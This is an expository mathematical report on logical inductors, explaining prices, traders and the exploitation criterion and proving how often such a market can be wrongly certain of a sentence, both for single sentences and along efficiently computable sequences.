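# Certainty in logical inductors: how often they can be wrong at probability one, and how they leave it

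## Logical inductors: prices, traders and exploitation

A logical inductor is a computable process that gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1, its probability of being true. It revises these probabilities day by day while a theorem prover runs in the background. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the notion and defined it by a single condition. When the probabilities are treated as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on the sentences, no trading program that runs in reasonable time should be able to make unlimited profit at limited risk.

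### Uncertainty about settled questions

Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of π, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an introduction for mathematicians, points out that this is odd because the digit isn't random. It has one value, which a long enough calculation would reveal, so we are uncertain only because we lack computing time. This is usually called logical uncertainty, to distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight.

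Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this is a theorem of arithmetic, and "1+1=2" implies it, since any statement implies a theorem. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of "1+1=2". Garrabrant and colleagues use this example, but the complaint is much older. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to work it out to comply with the theory, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) starts from this problem.

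A classical argument for the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for logical questions, because a bookmaker who has already computed the answer can always win money from someone who has not. Logical induction relaxes the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power and by allowing the reasoner to lose some money, as long as the total loss stays bounded.

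### Prices, proofs and worlds

Let Γ be a consistent set of axioms that a computer program can list. The example throughout is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A deductive process is a computable procedure that reveals the theorems of Γ in steps, called days. By day n it has produced a finite set of theorems D_n, which contains the previous day's set. For instance, D_n might hold every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

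A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price P_n(φ) is a rational number from 0 to 1, inclusive, and is what one share of the sentence φ costs on day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell at the listed prices. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, in which the reasoner fills in the nth column on day n. This layout separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people would have to count before saying whether a sum of seventeen ones is even.

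Logical induction uses worlds to handle sentences that have not been proved or refuted. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects Boolean logic (for example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are). In the early days, many plausible worlds are inconsistent with the theory, because they make some theorem false that the deductive process has not yet proved. These worlds stop being plausible as the proofs come in, and in the limit only the worlds consistent with the theory remain. If φ is independent, meaning that the theory neither proves nor refutes it, then φ is true in some of the remaining worlds and false in others.

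Worlds settle the value of shares. In each world, a share in exactly one of a sentence and its negation is worth a dollar, so their prices can sensibly add up to 1. Paying out on a share when a proof appears would have been simpler, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this would create a market in whether sentences are provable. An independent sentence and its negation would then both deserve a price of 0, since neither would ever pay.

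### Traders

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at that day's prices. A trader may sell shares it does not own, in which case it receives the price now and owes a dollar per share in any world where the sentence is true. Buying one share of φ at price p adds 1 − p to the trader's net worth in the worlds where φ is true and subtracts p in the others. Selling one does the reverse.

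Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's order. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The outlay is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 in every plausible world, and the trader owes nothing on the three shares of "1+1≠2". The trader is then $1.53 ahead in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false. In worlds where it is true, the trader owes $1 on the Goldbach share and is 53 cents ahead.

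A trader counts only if its sequence of strategies is efficiently computable. This means that a program can write down the sequence's nth member in time polynomial in n, that is, in at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. The definition will later apply to sequences of sentences as well. A sentence can be easy to write down but hard to decide. For example, "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, stays short as n increases, but Ack(n,n) grows so fast that checking the sentence becomes infeasible for any physical computer almost at once. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) remark in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the abridged version of their paper, that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. A tighter limit, say n² steps, would give inductors that run faster but detect fewer patterns.

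### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

A strategy may depend on prices, including those of the same day, so self-referential sentences can cause a problem. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express such sentences because the market is a computation, and arithmetic can describe computations. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and everyone should buy. If it is 50 cents or more, χ is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents trades at every price, so there is no price at which the market could settle.

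Garrabrant and colleagues remove the difficulty by requiring the number of shares in each order to be a continuous function of the prices. In practice a strategy is a formula made up of prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximum and a safe form of division. A trader that wants to act when a quantity x exceeds a threshold y cannot use a sharp test. It uses a ramp, Ind_δ(x > y), where δ is some small positive number:

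- 0 if x ≤ y
- (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ
- 1 if x > y + δ

The ramp is zero at or below the threshold and rises to one over a distance of δ. Suppose a trader buys 1 − 2·Ind_δ(P_n(χ) > 0.5) shares of χ, with δ equal to one cent. It buys one share at prices up to 50 cents and sells one at 51 cents or more. At 50.5 cents it doesn't trade, so the market can settle there, even though χ is false at that price and the trader is missing a profit. With a smaller δ, the trader would switch from buying to selling closer to 50 cents, but the switch would still be gradual. In effect, a trader can respond to prices only with finite precision, though it can choose how fine that precision is.

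### Exploitation and the criterion

The standard example in Garrabrant and colleagues of a market that loses money for ever is one that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, even after the sentence is proved. A trader buys one share each day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on, say, day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and in a plausible world where "1+1=2" is false its shares are worth nothing, so $49.50 is the largest loss it ever faces. On day 100 the proof rules out those worlds, and the trader holds 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100 in every remaining plausible world. It gains 50 cents a day from then on, and on day 1,000 it is $500 ahead.

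The general definition keeps both features of this case. Write T_i for the trader's order on day i, including the cash that it pays or receives, and W(T_1 + … + T_n) for its net worth after day n according to the world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

W(T_1 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

is bounded below and unbounded above. Bounded below means that there is some fixed sum, perhaps large, beyond which the trader is never in debt on any day in any plausible world. Unbounded above means that, for any amount one cares to name, there is a day on which the trader's net worth exceeds that amount in at least one plausible world.

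The second half can be met without anyone ever paying the trader. If a trader spends a total of one dollar, and its holdings would be worth more and more in some world that the deductive process never rules out, it has exploited the market. The trader doesn't have to deal in provable sentences either. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. A trader that can repeat this purchase forever exploits the market.

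A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is a logical inductor, and it is a logical inductor over Γ if the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with Γ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still uses this definition.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor, and they give an algorithm that produces its prices. They acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical. It behaves well only in the long run, and they have only poor bounds on how long that takes. But anything that follows from the logical induction criterion holds for every market that meets it, however its prices are produced.

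### Certainty, and two ways to count mistakes

Prices run from 0 to 1 inclusive, so a market can post a price of exactly 1 on a sentence that nobody has proved. Here, certainty means a price of exactly 1, and near-certainty means a price just below it. A reasoner at 0.99 will pay 99 cents for the chance of a dollar, while a reasoner at 1 will pay the whole dollar for something that can never be worth more. Cromwell's law is the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false, because a reasoner who updates by Bayesian conditioning can never leave them. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a reasoner with some other way to lower her probabilities can follow a weaker rule, which is that her beliefs should not be *stuck* at 1 without a proof. A retraction is a fall in the price of a sentence after it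 has stood at exactly 1.

Trading strategies must be continuous in prices, so no trader can respond to a price of 1 and ignore every price below it. For example, the ramp Ind_δ(P_n(φ) > 1 − δ) equals 1 only when the price is exactly 1, but it already equals 1/2 at a price of 1 − δ/2.

Certainty in a sentence could count as a mistake because the sentence is false or because it is refutable, meaning that the theory proves its negation. A false sentence need not be refutable. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If its axioms are true of the natural numbers, as is usually assumed, it cannot refute its consistency either. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is then false but not refutable.

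| Sentence | Status in Peano arithmetic | Certainty in it is |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" | theorem | correct |
| "1+1≠2" | refutable, false | a mistake of certainty and an unproved certainty |
| "Peano arithmetic is consistent" | independent, true | an unproved certainty |
| "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" | independent, false | a mistake of certainty and an unproved certainty |

An unproved certainty is certainty in a sentence that is not a theorem. A theorem priced at 1 before it is proved does not count. A certainty can also be false without being unproved. A consistent theory can have a false axiom (such as "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", added to Peano arithmetic), and a logical inductor over that theory will move towards certainty in a falsehood. No trader can keep profiting by betting against that falsehood, because the theory's proofs eventually rule out every world in which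 it is false.

We can count a market's mistakes at probability one in two ways. We can follow one row of the spreadsheet and count the days on which the price of a fixed sentence φ is wrongly 1. Or we can follow a diagonal, taking an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, and count the days n on which P_n(φ_n) is wrongly 1. The two counts can differ enormously because there are infinitely many rows. A market could make only finitely many mistakes in each row and still make a new one, about a different sentence, every day.

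## A single sentence: certainty without proof lasts only finitely many days

If the theory does not prove a sentence φ, the price in φ's row of the spreadsheet is exactly 1 on only finitely many days, whether φ is refutable or independent, and whether it is true or false. This follows from two theorems about logical inductors in Garrabrant and colleagues: the price of every sentence converges to a limit, written P_∞(φ) for φ, and that limit is below 1 unless the sentence is a theorem.

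Let g = 1 − P_∞(φ), which is positive because φ is not a theorem. Since the price converges, it eventually stays within g/2 of its limit, and therefore at or below 1 − g/2. If the limit price is 0.94, for example, then g is 0.06 and the price eventually stays at or below 0.97. The price of φ can therefore be 1 on only finitely many days, and if it ever is, a retraction must follow.

The work lies in the two theorems. The proof of each describes a trader that would exploit any market in which the theorem failed.

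### Prices converge

Suppose that the price of φ never settled. Then there would be two prices, say 50 and 70 cents, such that it fell below the lower one infinitely often and rose above the higher one infinitely often. A trader could buy one share of φ when the price is below 50 cents, sell it when the price is above 70 cents, and repeat. Each round earns at least 20 cents. After each sale the trader holds no shares, so its profit does not depend on whether φ is true. After 500 rounds it is at least $100 ahead, and it has never risked more than the price of its first share.

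The trader in the full proof replaces these abrupt switches with ramps. It starts to buy when the price drops below 55 cents and completes its share at 50 cents. At 52.5 cents, for example, it buys half of what it still needs for a whole share. It sells gradually in the same way between 65 and 70 cents. It may earn as little as 10 cents on each share, but its total profit is still unlimited.

The trader also has to keep track of its holdings, and Garrabrant and colleagues never let it hold more than one share. If it bought a share on every cheap day, it might buy 10 shares in a row and sell them, then buy 100 and sell them, then 1,000. It would profit from every batch, but each batch would cost far more than the earlier ones had earned. Just before each sale, its net worth in worlds where φ is false would reach a new low. These lows would have no bound, so the trader would not count as exploiting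 the market.

Because prices converge, the price of a sentence cannot alternate between 1 and 0.9 forever. If the price is 1 on infinitely many days, its limit must be 1. It remains to show that only theorems have a limit price of 1.

### Refutable sentences go to 0

The easy case is a refutable sentence, whose limit price must be 0. Suppose that the theory refutes φ but the limit price of φ is 30 cents. From some day s on, the price always exceeds 20 cents and the deductive process has already refuted φ. A trader that sells one share a day from then on receives more than 20 cents each time and owes nothing in any plausible world, so it gains more than $200 every 1,000 days. No logical inductor allows this. The same argument, with buying in place of selling, shows that the limit price of a theorem is 1.

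The trader doesn't have to work out s, which could be very hard, because s is a number written into its program. The logical induction criterion excludes every efficiently computable trader that exploits the market, including those that nobody could identify, so it is enough that a trader with the right number exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trader to show that if the theory proves φ and ψ are not both true, then the limit price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limit prices. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that these conditions together make the limit prices a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory, a property called limit coherence. The limit prices of a sentence and its negation therefore add up to 1.

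A refutable sentence has a limit price of 0, so its price can exceed one cent on only finitely many days. But limit coherence allows an independent sentence to have a limit price of 1, because a probability distribution could put all its weight on worlds where that sentence is true.

### Independent sentences stay below 1

The second theorem, non-dogmatism, closes this gap. If the theory does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if it does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0. Certainty concerns the first half. Garrabrant and colleagues write out only the proof of the second half, in which a trader buys φ as its price falls towards 0. They leave the first half to the reader because its proof is the same with selling in place of buying.

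Suppose φ is not a theorem but its price tends to 1. A trader sells one share of φ once the price is above 1/2, another once it is above 3/4, a third once it is above 7/8, and so on. If φ is true, the trader owes a dollar on each share but has already received most of it. If φ is false, the trader keeps everything it received.

| Share | Sold at a price above | Largest loss if φ is true | Smallest gain if φ is false |
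|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 2nd | 75 cents | 25 cents | 75 cents |
| 3rd | 87.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents |
| 4th | 93.75 cents | 6.25 cents | 93.75 cents |
| First four together | | 93.75 cents | $3.06 |

The possible losses halve with each share, so they never add up to more than a dollar, and after k shares the trader is at least k − 1 dollars ahead in any world where φ is false. Because the theory does not prove φ, at least one such world is consistent with the theory and remains plausible on every day, even if φ is in fact true. The price tends to 1, so it eventually passes every threshold, and the trader's net worth in that world grows without bound. The trader therefore exploits the market.

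To keep the strategy continuous, the trader sells each share in fractions. It starts selling the first share when the price passes 50 cents and finishes when the price reaches 75 cents, then starts selling the second.

How far below 1 must the limit price be? The Occam bounds in Garrabrant and colleagues give an answer in terms of complexity. There is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence φ that is not a theorem,

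P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Here κ(φ) is the prefix complexity of φ, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ on some fixed universal computer. If a sentence takes ten more bits to specify, its guaranteed gap is about a thousand times smaller, so the guarantee is stronger for simple independent sentences than for complicated ones. The constant is the same for all sentences, but the theorem does not give its value, so the formula is better for comparing sentences than for calculating the limit price of any one of them. The formula also applies only to the limit, and gives no date by which the price must come down.

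The Occam bounds are too weak for some infinite families of sentences. One example is the infinite list of axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets, when the inductor's own theory contains only pure logic. If the inductor's limit prices treated each axiom as an independent coin toss, the first twenty would all be true with probability less than one in a million, and the whole list with probability 0. The inductor would in effect be certain that some axiom is false. The Occam bounds do not rule this out, because the minimum price they guarantee for a conjunction of axioms shrinks towards 0 as more axioms are added. Garrabrant and colleagues rule it out with a stronger result, uniform non-dogmatism. For any sequence of sentences that a program can list and that are together consistent with the theory, a single positive number lies below all of the limit prices. If that number is ε for the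 conjunctions of ZFC axioms, then "at least one of the first n axioms is false" has a limit price of at most 1 − ε, however large n is.

### Any finite number of mistakes is possible

None of this limits what a logical inductor does in its first thousand or million days. If two markets post the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if someone completely ruins its beliefs on the 23rd day, say by setting every price to 0.

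On day 23, the ruined market prices "1+1=2" at zero. A trader could take a million shares and make a million dollars, but only once, and exploiting a market requires unbounded profits. The proof makes this precise by copying traders from one market to the other. If some trader exploits the ruined market, we can copy it and write the ruined prices for day 23 into the copy's program, so that the copy uses them in place of the original market's prices for that day. From day 24 on, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so the difference between their net worths stays bounded. Since the first trader's profits are unbounded and its losses bounded, the same is true of the copy, which therefore exploits the original market. But the original market is a logical inductor and can't be exploited, so no trader exploits the ruined market.

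If we change any logical inductor so that its price for "1+1≠2" is 1 on each of the first million days, it is still a logical inductor, but it makes at least a million mistakes of certainty about that sentence. Any numerical bound on such mistakes therefore has to depend on the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that an inductor may become fully certain too early, for instance that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. This breaks Cromwell's law, but the inductor does not stay certain.

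At the other extreme, a logical inductor need never be certain of anything. On day n, the algorithm in Garrabrant and colleagues searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which a particular mixture of traders would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Every list close enough to an exact solution passes this test, and some of these lists have every price strictly below 1. A version of the algorithm that accepts only lists with every price below 1 still produces a logical inductor, and its price for "1+1=2" approaches 1 without ever reaching it.

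### No program can compute when the price is down for good

For every logical inductor, no program can take a sentence and compute the last day on which the inductor is wrongly near-certain of it, provided that the theory can describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can. If only prices of exactly 1 count, the task can be trivial, since an inductor that never assigns a price of 1 has no such days.

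The proof is simplest with a low threshold. Suppose a program could take any sentence and output a deadline after which the sentence's price never exceeds 40 cents if the sentence is refutable. We could then sort all sentences into two piles. Given φ, we compute the deadlines for φ and its negation, and read the market's prices after the later deadline until one of the two sentences costs more than 40 cents. This must happen eventually, because their limit prices add up to $1, so at least one is 50 cents or more. If φ costs more than 40 cents, it is not refutable, and it goes in the first pile. Otherwise its negation costs more than 40 cents, so the negation is not refutable. That means φ is not a theorem, and it goes in the second pile. Every theorem would end up in the first pile and every refutable sentence in the second.

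No program can do this. Arithmetic can express a sentence σ that is provably equivalent to "the sorting program puts σ in the second pile". If the program puts σ in the second pile, the theory can prove this by following the computation, so σ is a theorem and is in the wrong pile. If the program puts σ in the first pile, the theory can prove that too, so σ is refutable and is again in the wrong pile.

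For a threshold of 99 cents, we need more than two alternatives. Take any program e and the 200 sentences "e does not output i", where i runs from 0 to 199. A program has at most one output, so the limit prices of the 200 sentences "e outputs i" add up to at most 1, and at least one of these prices is 0.005 or less. For that i, "e does not output i" has a limit price of at least 0.995. Compute the deadlines for all 200 sentences, then wait for a day after the last deadline when some "e does not output i" costs more than 99 cents. That sentence is not refutable, so e does not output i. But we can write a program that applies this procedure to its own code and outputs the i it finds, which is a contradiction. With enough alternatives, the same argument works for any threshold below 1.

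Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can take a sentence φ and a margin ε and give a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always exceeds 1 − ε. With such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the function gives, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. By non-dogmatism, the second search succeeds whenever φ is not a theorem, so one of the two always ends. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic.

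### True generalisations also stay below 1

Non-dogmatism keeps the limit price of an unprovable sentence below 1, whether the sentence is true or false. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of Peano arithmetic, so its limit price is strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorems do not require this price to be high.

The inductor does much better on finite versions of the claim. Let f be any computable function. On day n, consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols". The price of this sentence tends to 1 as n increases, even if f(n) is the Ackermann number Ack(n,n) and nobody could ever check that many proofs. Each of these sentences is a theorem, since one could in principle check every proof up to the given length. The general statement is not a theorem, because in some worlds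 consistent with the axioms, a non-standard number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction. Non-standard numbers obey the axioms but are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The deductive process never rules these worlds out, so a trader can always hold shares that pay only in them.

Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a generalisation should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances, and in the limit all of them. Logical inductors don't meet this condition. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a generalisation over all proofs, and every instance of it is a theorem, yet its limit price is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet Gaifman's condition, are non-dogmatic and satisfy a very weak form of coherence. Logical inductors meet the last two requirements but not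 the first.

The other choice might look like a simple pricing rule for generalisations whose instances can be checked one by one. The rule prices a generalisation at 1 − 1/n after n instances without a counterexample, and at 0 once a counterexample turns up. Every true generalisation of this kind has a limit price of 1. But the rule gives a price of 0.999 after a thousand successes, even if an obvious pattern shows that the next instance will fail. It also gives "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" a limit price of 0, although the axioms don't rule it out.

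That second feature matters for hypothetical reasoning. One can condition a logical inductor on a sentence ψ by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ (with a cap at 1). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added as an axiom. Their proof relies on ψ having a positive limit price whenever it is consistent with the theory. So an inductor's lasting doubt about the consistency of arithmetic allows it to reason sensibly about what would follow if arithmetic were inconsistent. Someone who is sure that "number" can only mean an ordinary number may still think this is a poor reason to doubt a true sentence.

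### Does "finitely many" constrain anything?

One objection is that nobody could observe a violation of this result, because we only see finitely many days of prices. By closure under finite perturbations, any such record could be the start of a logical inductor. For example, a market that has been certain of "1+1≠2" for a billion days has not yet violated the criterion.

This is correct as a point about observation. The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day, and no amount of testing could show that a system satisfies it. Other limit theorems have a similar but usually milder weakness. Any finite record of coin tosses is compatible with heads coming up half the time in the long run, but a statistician can also say how improbable a long run of tails would be. Logical inductors have no comparable rate, because there is no computable bound on how long theorems and refutable sentences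 take to settle.

Closure under finite perturbations means only that the criterion cannot guarantee good early prices. The objection does not show that any particular inductor's early prices are bad. The million days of certainty in "1+1≠2" came from someone overwriting the prices by hand. A specific algorithm with a fixed order of traders produces specific prices on day 23, which may be good or bad.

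The objection also doesn't affect what we can learn from how a market sets its prices. A market might have a rule that any price that reaches 1 stays there for ever. If the price of even one sentence that is not a theorem ever reaches 1, that market is not a logical inductor, because the trader that sells above 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on will exploit it. If we know the rule, we can conclude this on the first day the price is 1.

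## Efficiently computable sequences: why endless false certainty would be exploited

Along any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, a logical inductor gives φ_n a price of exactly 1 on day n for only finitely many refutable φ_n. The result for single sentences doesn't imply this, because it allows a market to be wrong about a different sentence every day. A logical inductor can still price infinitely many refutable φ_n at 0.99, or at any other fixed price below 1.

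### Sequences in which every sentence is refutable

The easiest sequences contain only refutable sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ_n on day n then tends to 0, and that it tends to 1 if every sentence in the sequence is a theorem. They call this result provability induction, and it holds however long the proofs are.

One example is a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove that it does so on every input. For each n, the theory refutes "the output on input n is not 0, 1 or 2", because one could run the program and see. That run might not finish until long after day n, and the delay may grow with n, but the price of the nth sentence on day n still goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the sequence to the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After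 Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he had reason to trust the later ones before he could prove them.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φ_n on day n exceeded 10 cents infinitely often. A trader could sell one share at such a price, wait until the deductive process refuted the sentence, and then look for another chance to sell. It would keep at least 10 cents each time and never owe more than a dollar. If it didn't wait, its unsettled shares, and so its possible debts, could grow without limit as the proofs took longer and longer.

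The trader also has to detect when a refutation arrives, and it may not have time for a full check, so Garrabrant and colleagues give it a quick test. On day n, for each m up to n, the trader spends at most n steps checking whether the theorems known by day m settle the sentence. It treats the share as unsettled until one of these checks succeeds. It may detect a refutation very late, but it never counts one that hasn't happened.

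The result does not depend on pairing the nth sentence with the nth day. The even-numbered and odd-numbered members of the sequence each form an efficiently computable sequence, so the market must learn to price two new members a day. The same paper's persistence of knowledge theorem shows that the prices also stay low, because the highest price of φ_n on or after day n tends to 0.

### Sequences in which nobody knows which sentences are false

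Most interesting sequences mix theorems with refutable sentences. In the sequence "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", presumably about nine in ten sentences are refutable and the rest are theorems. Nobody knows an efficient way to list the refutable ones, so provability induction does not apply to them. A trader that sold at 10 cents and above would also sell many true sentences, and lose up to 90 cents on each.

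A trader that sells a sentence at a price of exactly 1 can't lose money, whether or not the sentence is true, because it receives a dollar and never owes more than a dollar. But its strategy must be continuous in the price, so it also has to sell at prices slightly below 1, where it can lose money. It therefore reduces the amount it risks every day. We derive this result from the definitions in Garrabrant and colleagues, but it is not one of their theorems.

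On day n, let δ = 2^(−n−1). The seller's order is to sell

Ind_δ(P_n(φ_n) > 1 − 2δ)

shares of φ_n. It sells nothing at prices up to 1 − 2^(−n), a fraction of a share just above that, and a whole share from 1 − 2^(−n−1) upwards. A program can write down this order in polynomial time, since δ has only about n binary digits.

If φ_n is true, the seller owes at most one dollar and has received more than 1 − 2^(−n) dollars per share, so it loses less than 2^(−n) dollars. These losses add up to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the seller is never more than a dollar in debt, on any day and in any world. If φ_n is false and its price was 1, the seller keeps a whole dollar.

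| Day n | Sells only above | Price of φ_n | Shares sold | Loss if φ_n is true | Gain if φ_n is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.4 | $0.16 | $0.24 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.4 | $0.04 | $0.36 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.99 | 1 | $0.01 | $0.99 |
| 6 | 0.984375 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1 |

If all six sentences in the table are true, the seller loses 21 cents. If φ_2 and φ_6 are false and the others are true, it gains $2 on those two and loses 21 cents on the rest, for a net gain of $1.79.

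Suppose the price was 1 for infinitely many refutable members of the sequence. Once the deductive process has refuted k of them, the seller is more than k − 1 dollars ahead in every plausible world. Since k can be as large as we like, the seller exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor. Unlike the trader behind provability induction, this seller does not have to wait for proofs, because its total risk is less than a dollar even if none arrive.

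A fixed threshold would not work, because the trader's losses could grow without limit. If it sold everything priced above 99 cents, and the market priced a sequence of truths at 99.5 cents, it would lose half a cent a day, or $5 every thousand days.

Mistakes of certainty also include false sentences that the theory cannot refute. If the axioms are true of the natural numbers, the world that makes exactly the true sentences true is plausible every day. In that world the seller keeps a dollar for each false sentence priced at 1, whether or not the theory can refute it. So if the axioms are true, a logical inductor makes only finitely many mistakes of certainty along any efficiently computable sequence.

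### Certainty before there is a proof

The same seller can fail to exploit a market that is certain of sentences that are never proved. Add to Peano arithmetic a name c for some natural number, with no axiom about which number it is, and let φ_n be "c is not n". None of these sentences is a theorem, but c has only one value, so at most one of them is false in any world. If the market prices φ_n at 1 on every day n, the seller's profit never exceeds a dollar.

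The trader does better if it sells more shares over time. On day n, let it sell n times as many shares as before, up to n whole shares, and divide δ by n, so that δ = 2^(−n−1)/n. It loses at most 2δ on each of n shares, which is 2^(−n) again, so its total risk is still less than a dollar. But on each day n when the price is 1, it takes in n dollars.

If φ_n is not a theorem, then some world plausible on day n makes φ_n false. In that world the seller is more than n − 1 dollars ahead. On day 1,000 of the example, the seller is more than $999 ahead in a world where c is 1,000, and a day later it is more than $1,000 ahead in a world where c is 1,001. The best world keeps changing, but this doesn't matter because exploitation depends on the seller's values across all days and all plausible worlds together. Unproved certainty can therefore also occur only finitely often along an efficiently computable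 sequence. This result is also derived in this report.

The argument also applies to sentences that will be proved later, because it needs only a world that is plausible on day n and makes φ_n false. Such a world exists whenever the theorems known by day n do not imply φ_n. So, with finitely many exceptions, the price of φ_n on day n is below 1 unless the deductive process has already settled φ_n. For the slow program above, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 long before the run ends, but from some day on it must be below 1 if the run hasn't finished by day n. Along such a sequence, a logical inductor eventually obeys the strict form of Cromwell's law.

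The definition of exploitation can seem too strict. Imagine a market that knew every theorem in advance and priced each one at 1 from the first day. On day 1,000, the seller could take in $1,000 for a theorem not yet proved, and would count as $1,000 ahead in a world where the theorem is false, even though that world is about to be ruled out. When the proof came, the seller would owe everything back. It would exploit the market by the definition without ever making a lasting profit.

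A logical inductor's limit prices are 1 on every theorem, so a market that posted them from the start would fail in this way. An online post, *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, reaches the same conclusion with a different trader. It uses a binary tree of sentences in which each level m has 2^m sentences, exactly one of them true, so at least one sentence on each level costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. The trader goes through the tree, spending a dollar on one sentence each day and selling its shares back the next day at the same price. It never risks more than that dollar, but it holds at least 2^m shares when it reaches such a sentence on level m, so its possible winnings grow without limit as m increases.

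The post takes this as a sign that the logical induction criterion is too strong, and suggests two ways to weaken it. We could count a trader as exploiting the market only if its wealth is unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability. Or we could require its wealth to tend to infinity, whereas brief peaks are enough under the present definition.

The case against endless false certainty survives either change. If infinitely many refutable sentences have a price of 1, the seller of single shares keeps getting richer in every world consistent with the theory, and it stays rich. The case against being certain of true sentences before they are proved is much weaker. In the example with the unknown number c, the seller of n shares receives at most one large payment in any one world, and it ends up with nothing if every φ_n is a theorem. Neither amended definition would count that as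 exploitation.

### A date for one algorithm

No single date holds for every logical inductor, because the class of logical inductors is closed under finite perturbations, but we can derive one for the algorithm in Garrabrant et al.

The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, and the kth trader joins the market on day k. For every whole number b, the algorithm includes a copy of that trader that can lose at most b dollars, and scales the copy's trades down by a factor of 2^(k+b). It then sets prices so that all the copies together gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all time. Since the other copies can lose at most $2 between them after scaling, no single scaled copy can gain more than $3. Before scaling, the copy of the kth trader that can lose at most $1 can therefore gain at most 3 · 2^(k+1) = 6 · 2^k dollars.

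The seller of n shares always loses less than $1, so a budget of $1 does not restrict it. If it is the kth trader on the list and the price of φ_n is 1 on day n before φ_n has been proved, it is more than n − 1 dollars ahead in some plausible world. This can therefore happen only when n is at most 6 · 2^k. After day 6 · 2^k, the algorithm is certain of φ_n on day n only if the deductive process has already settled φ_n.

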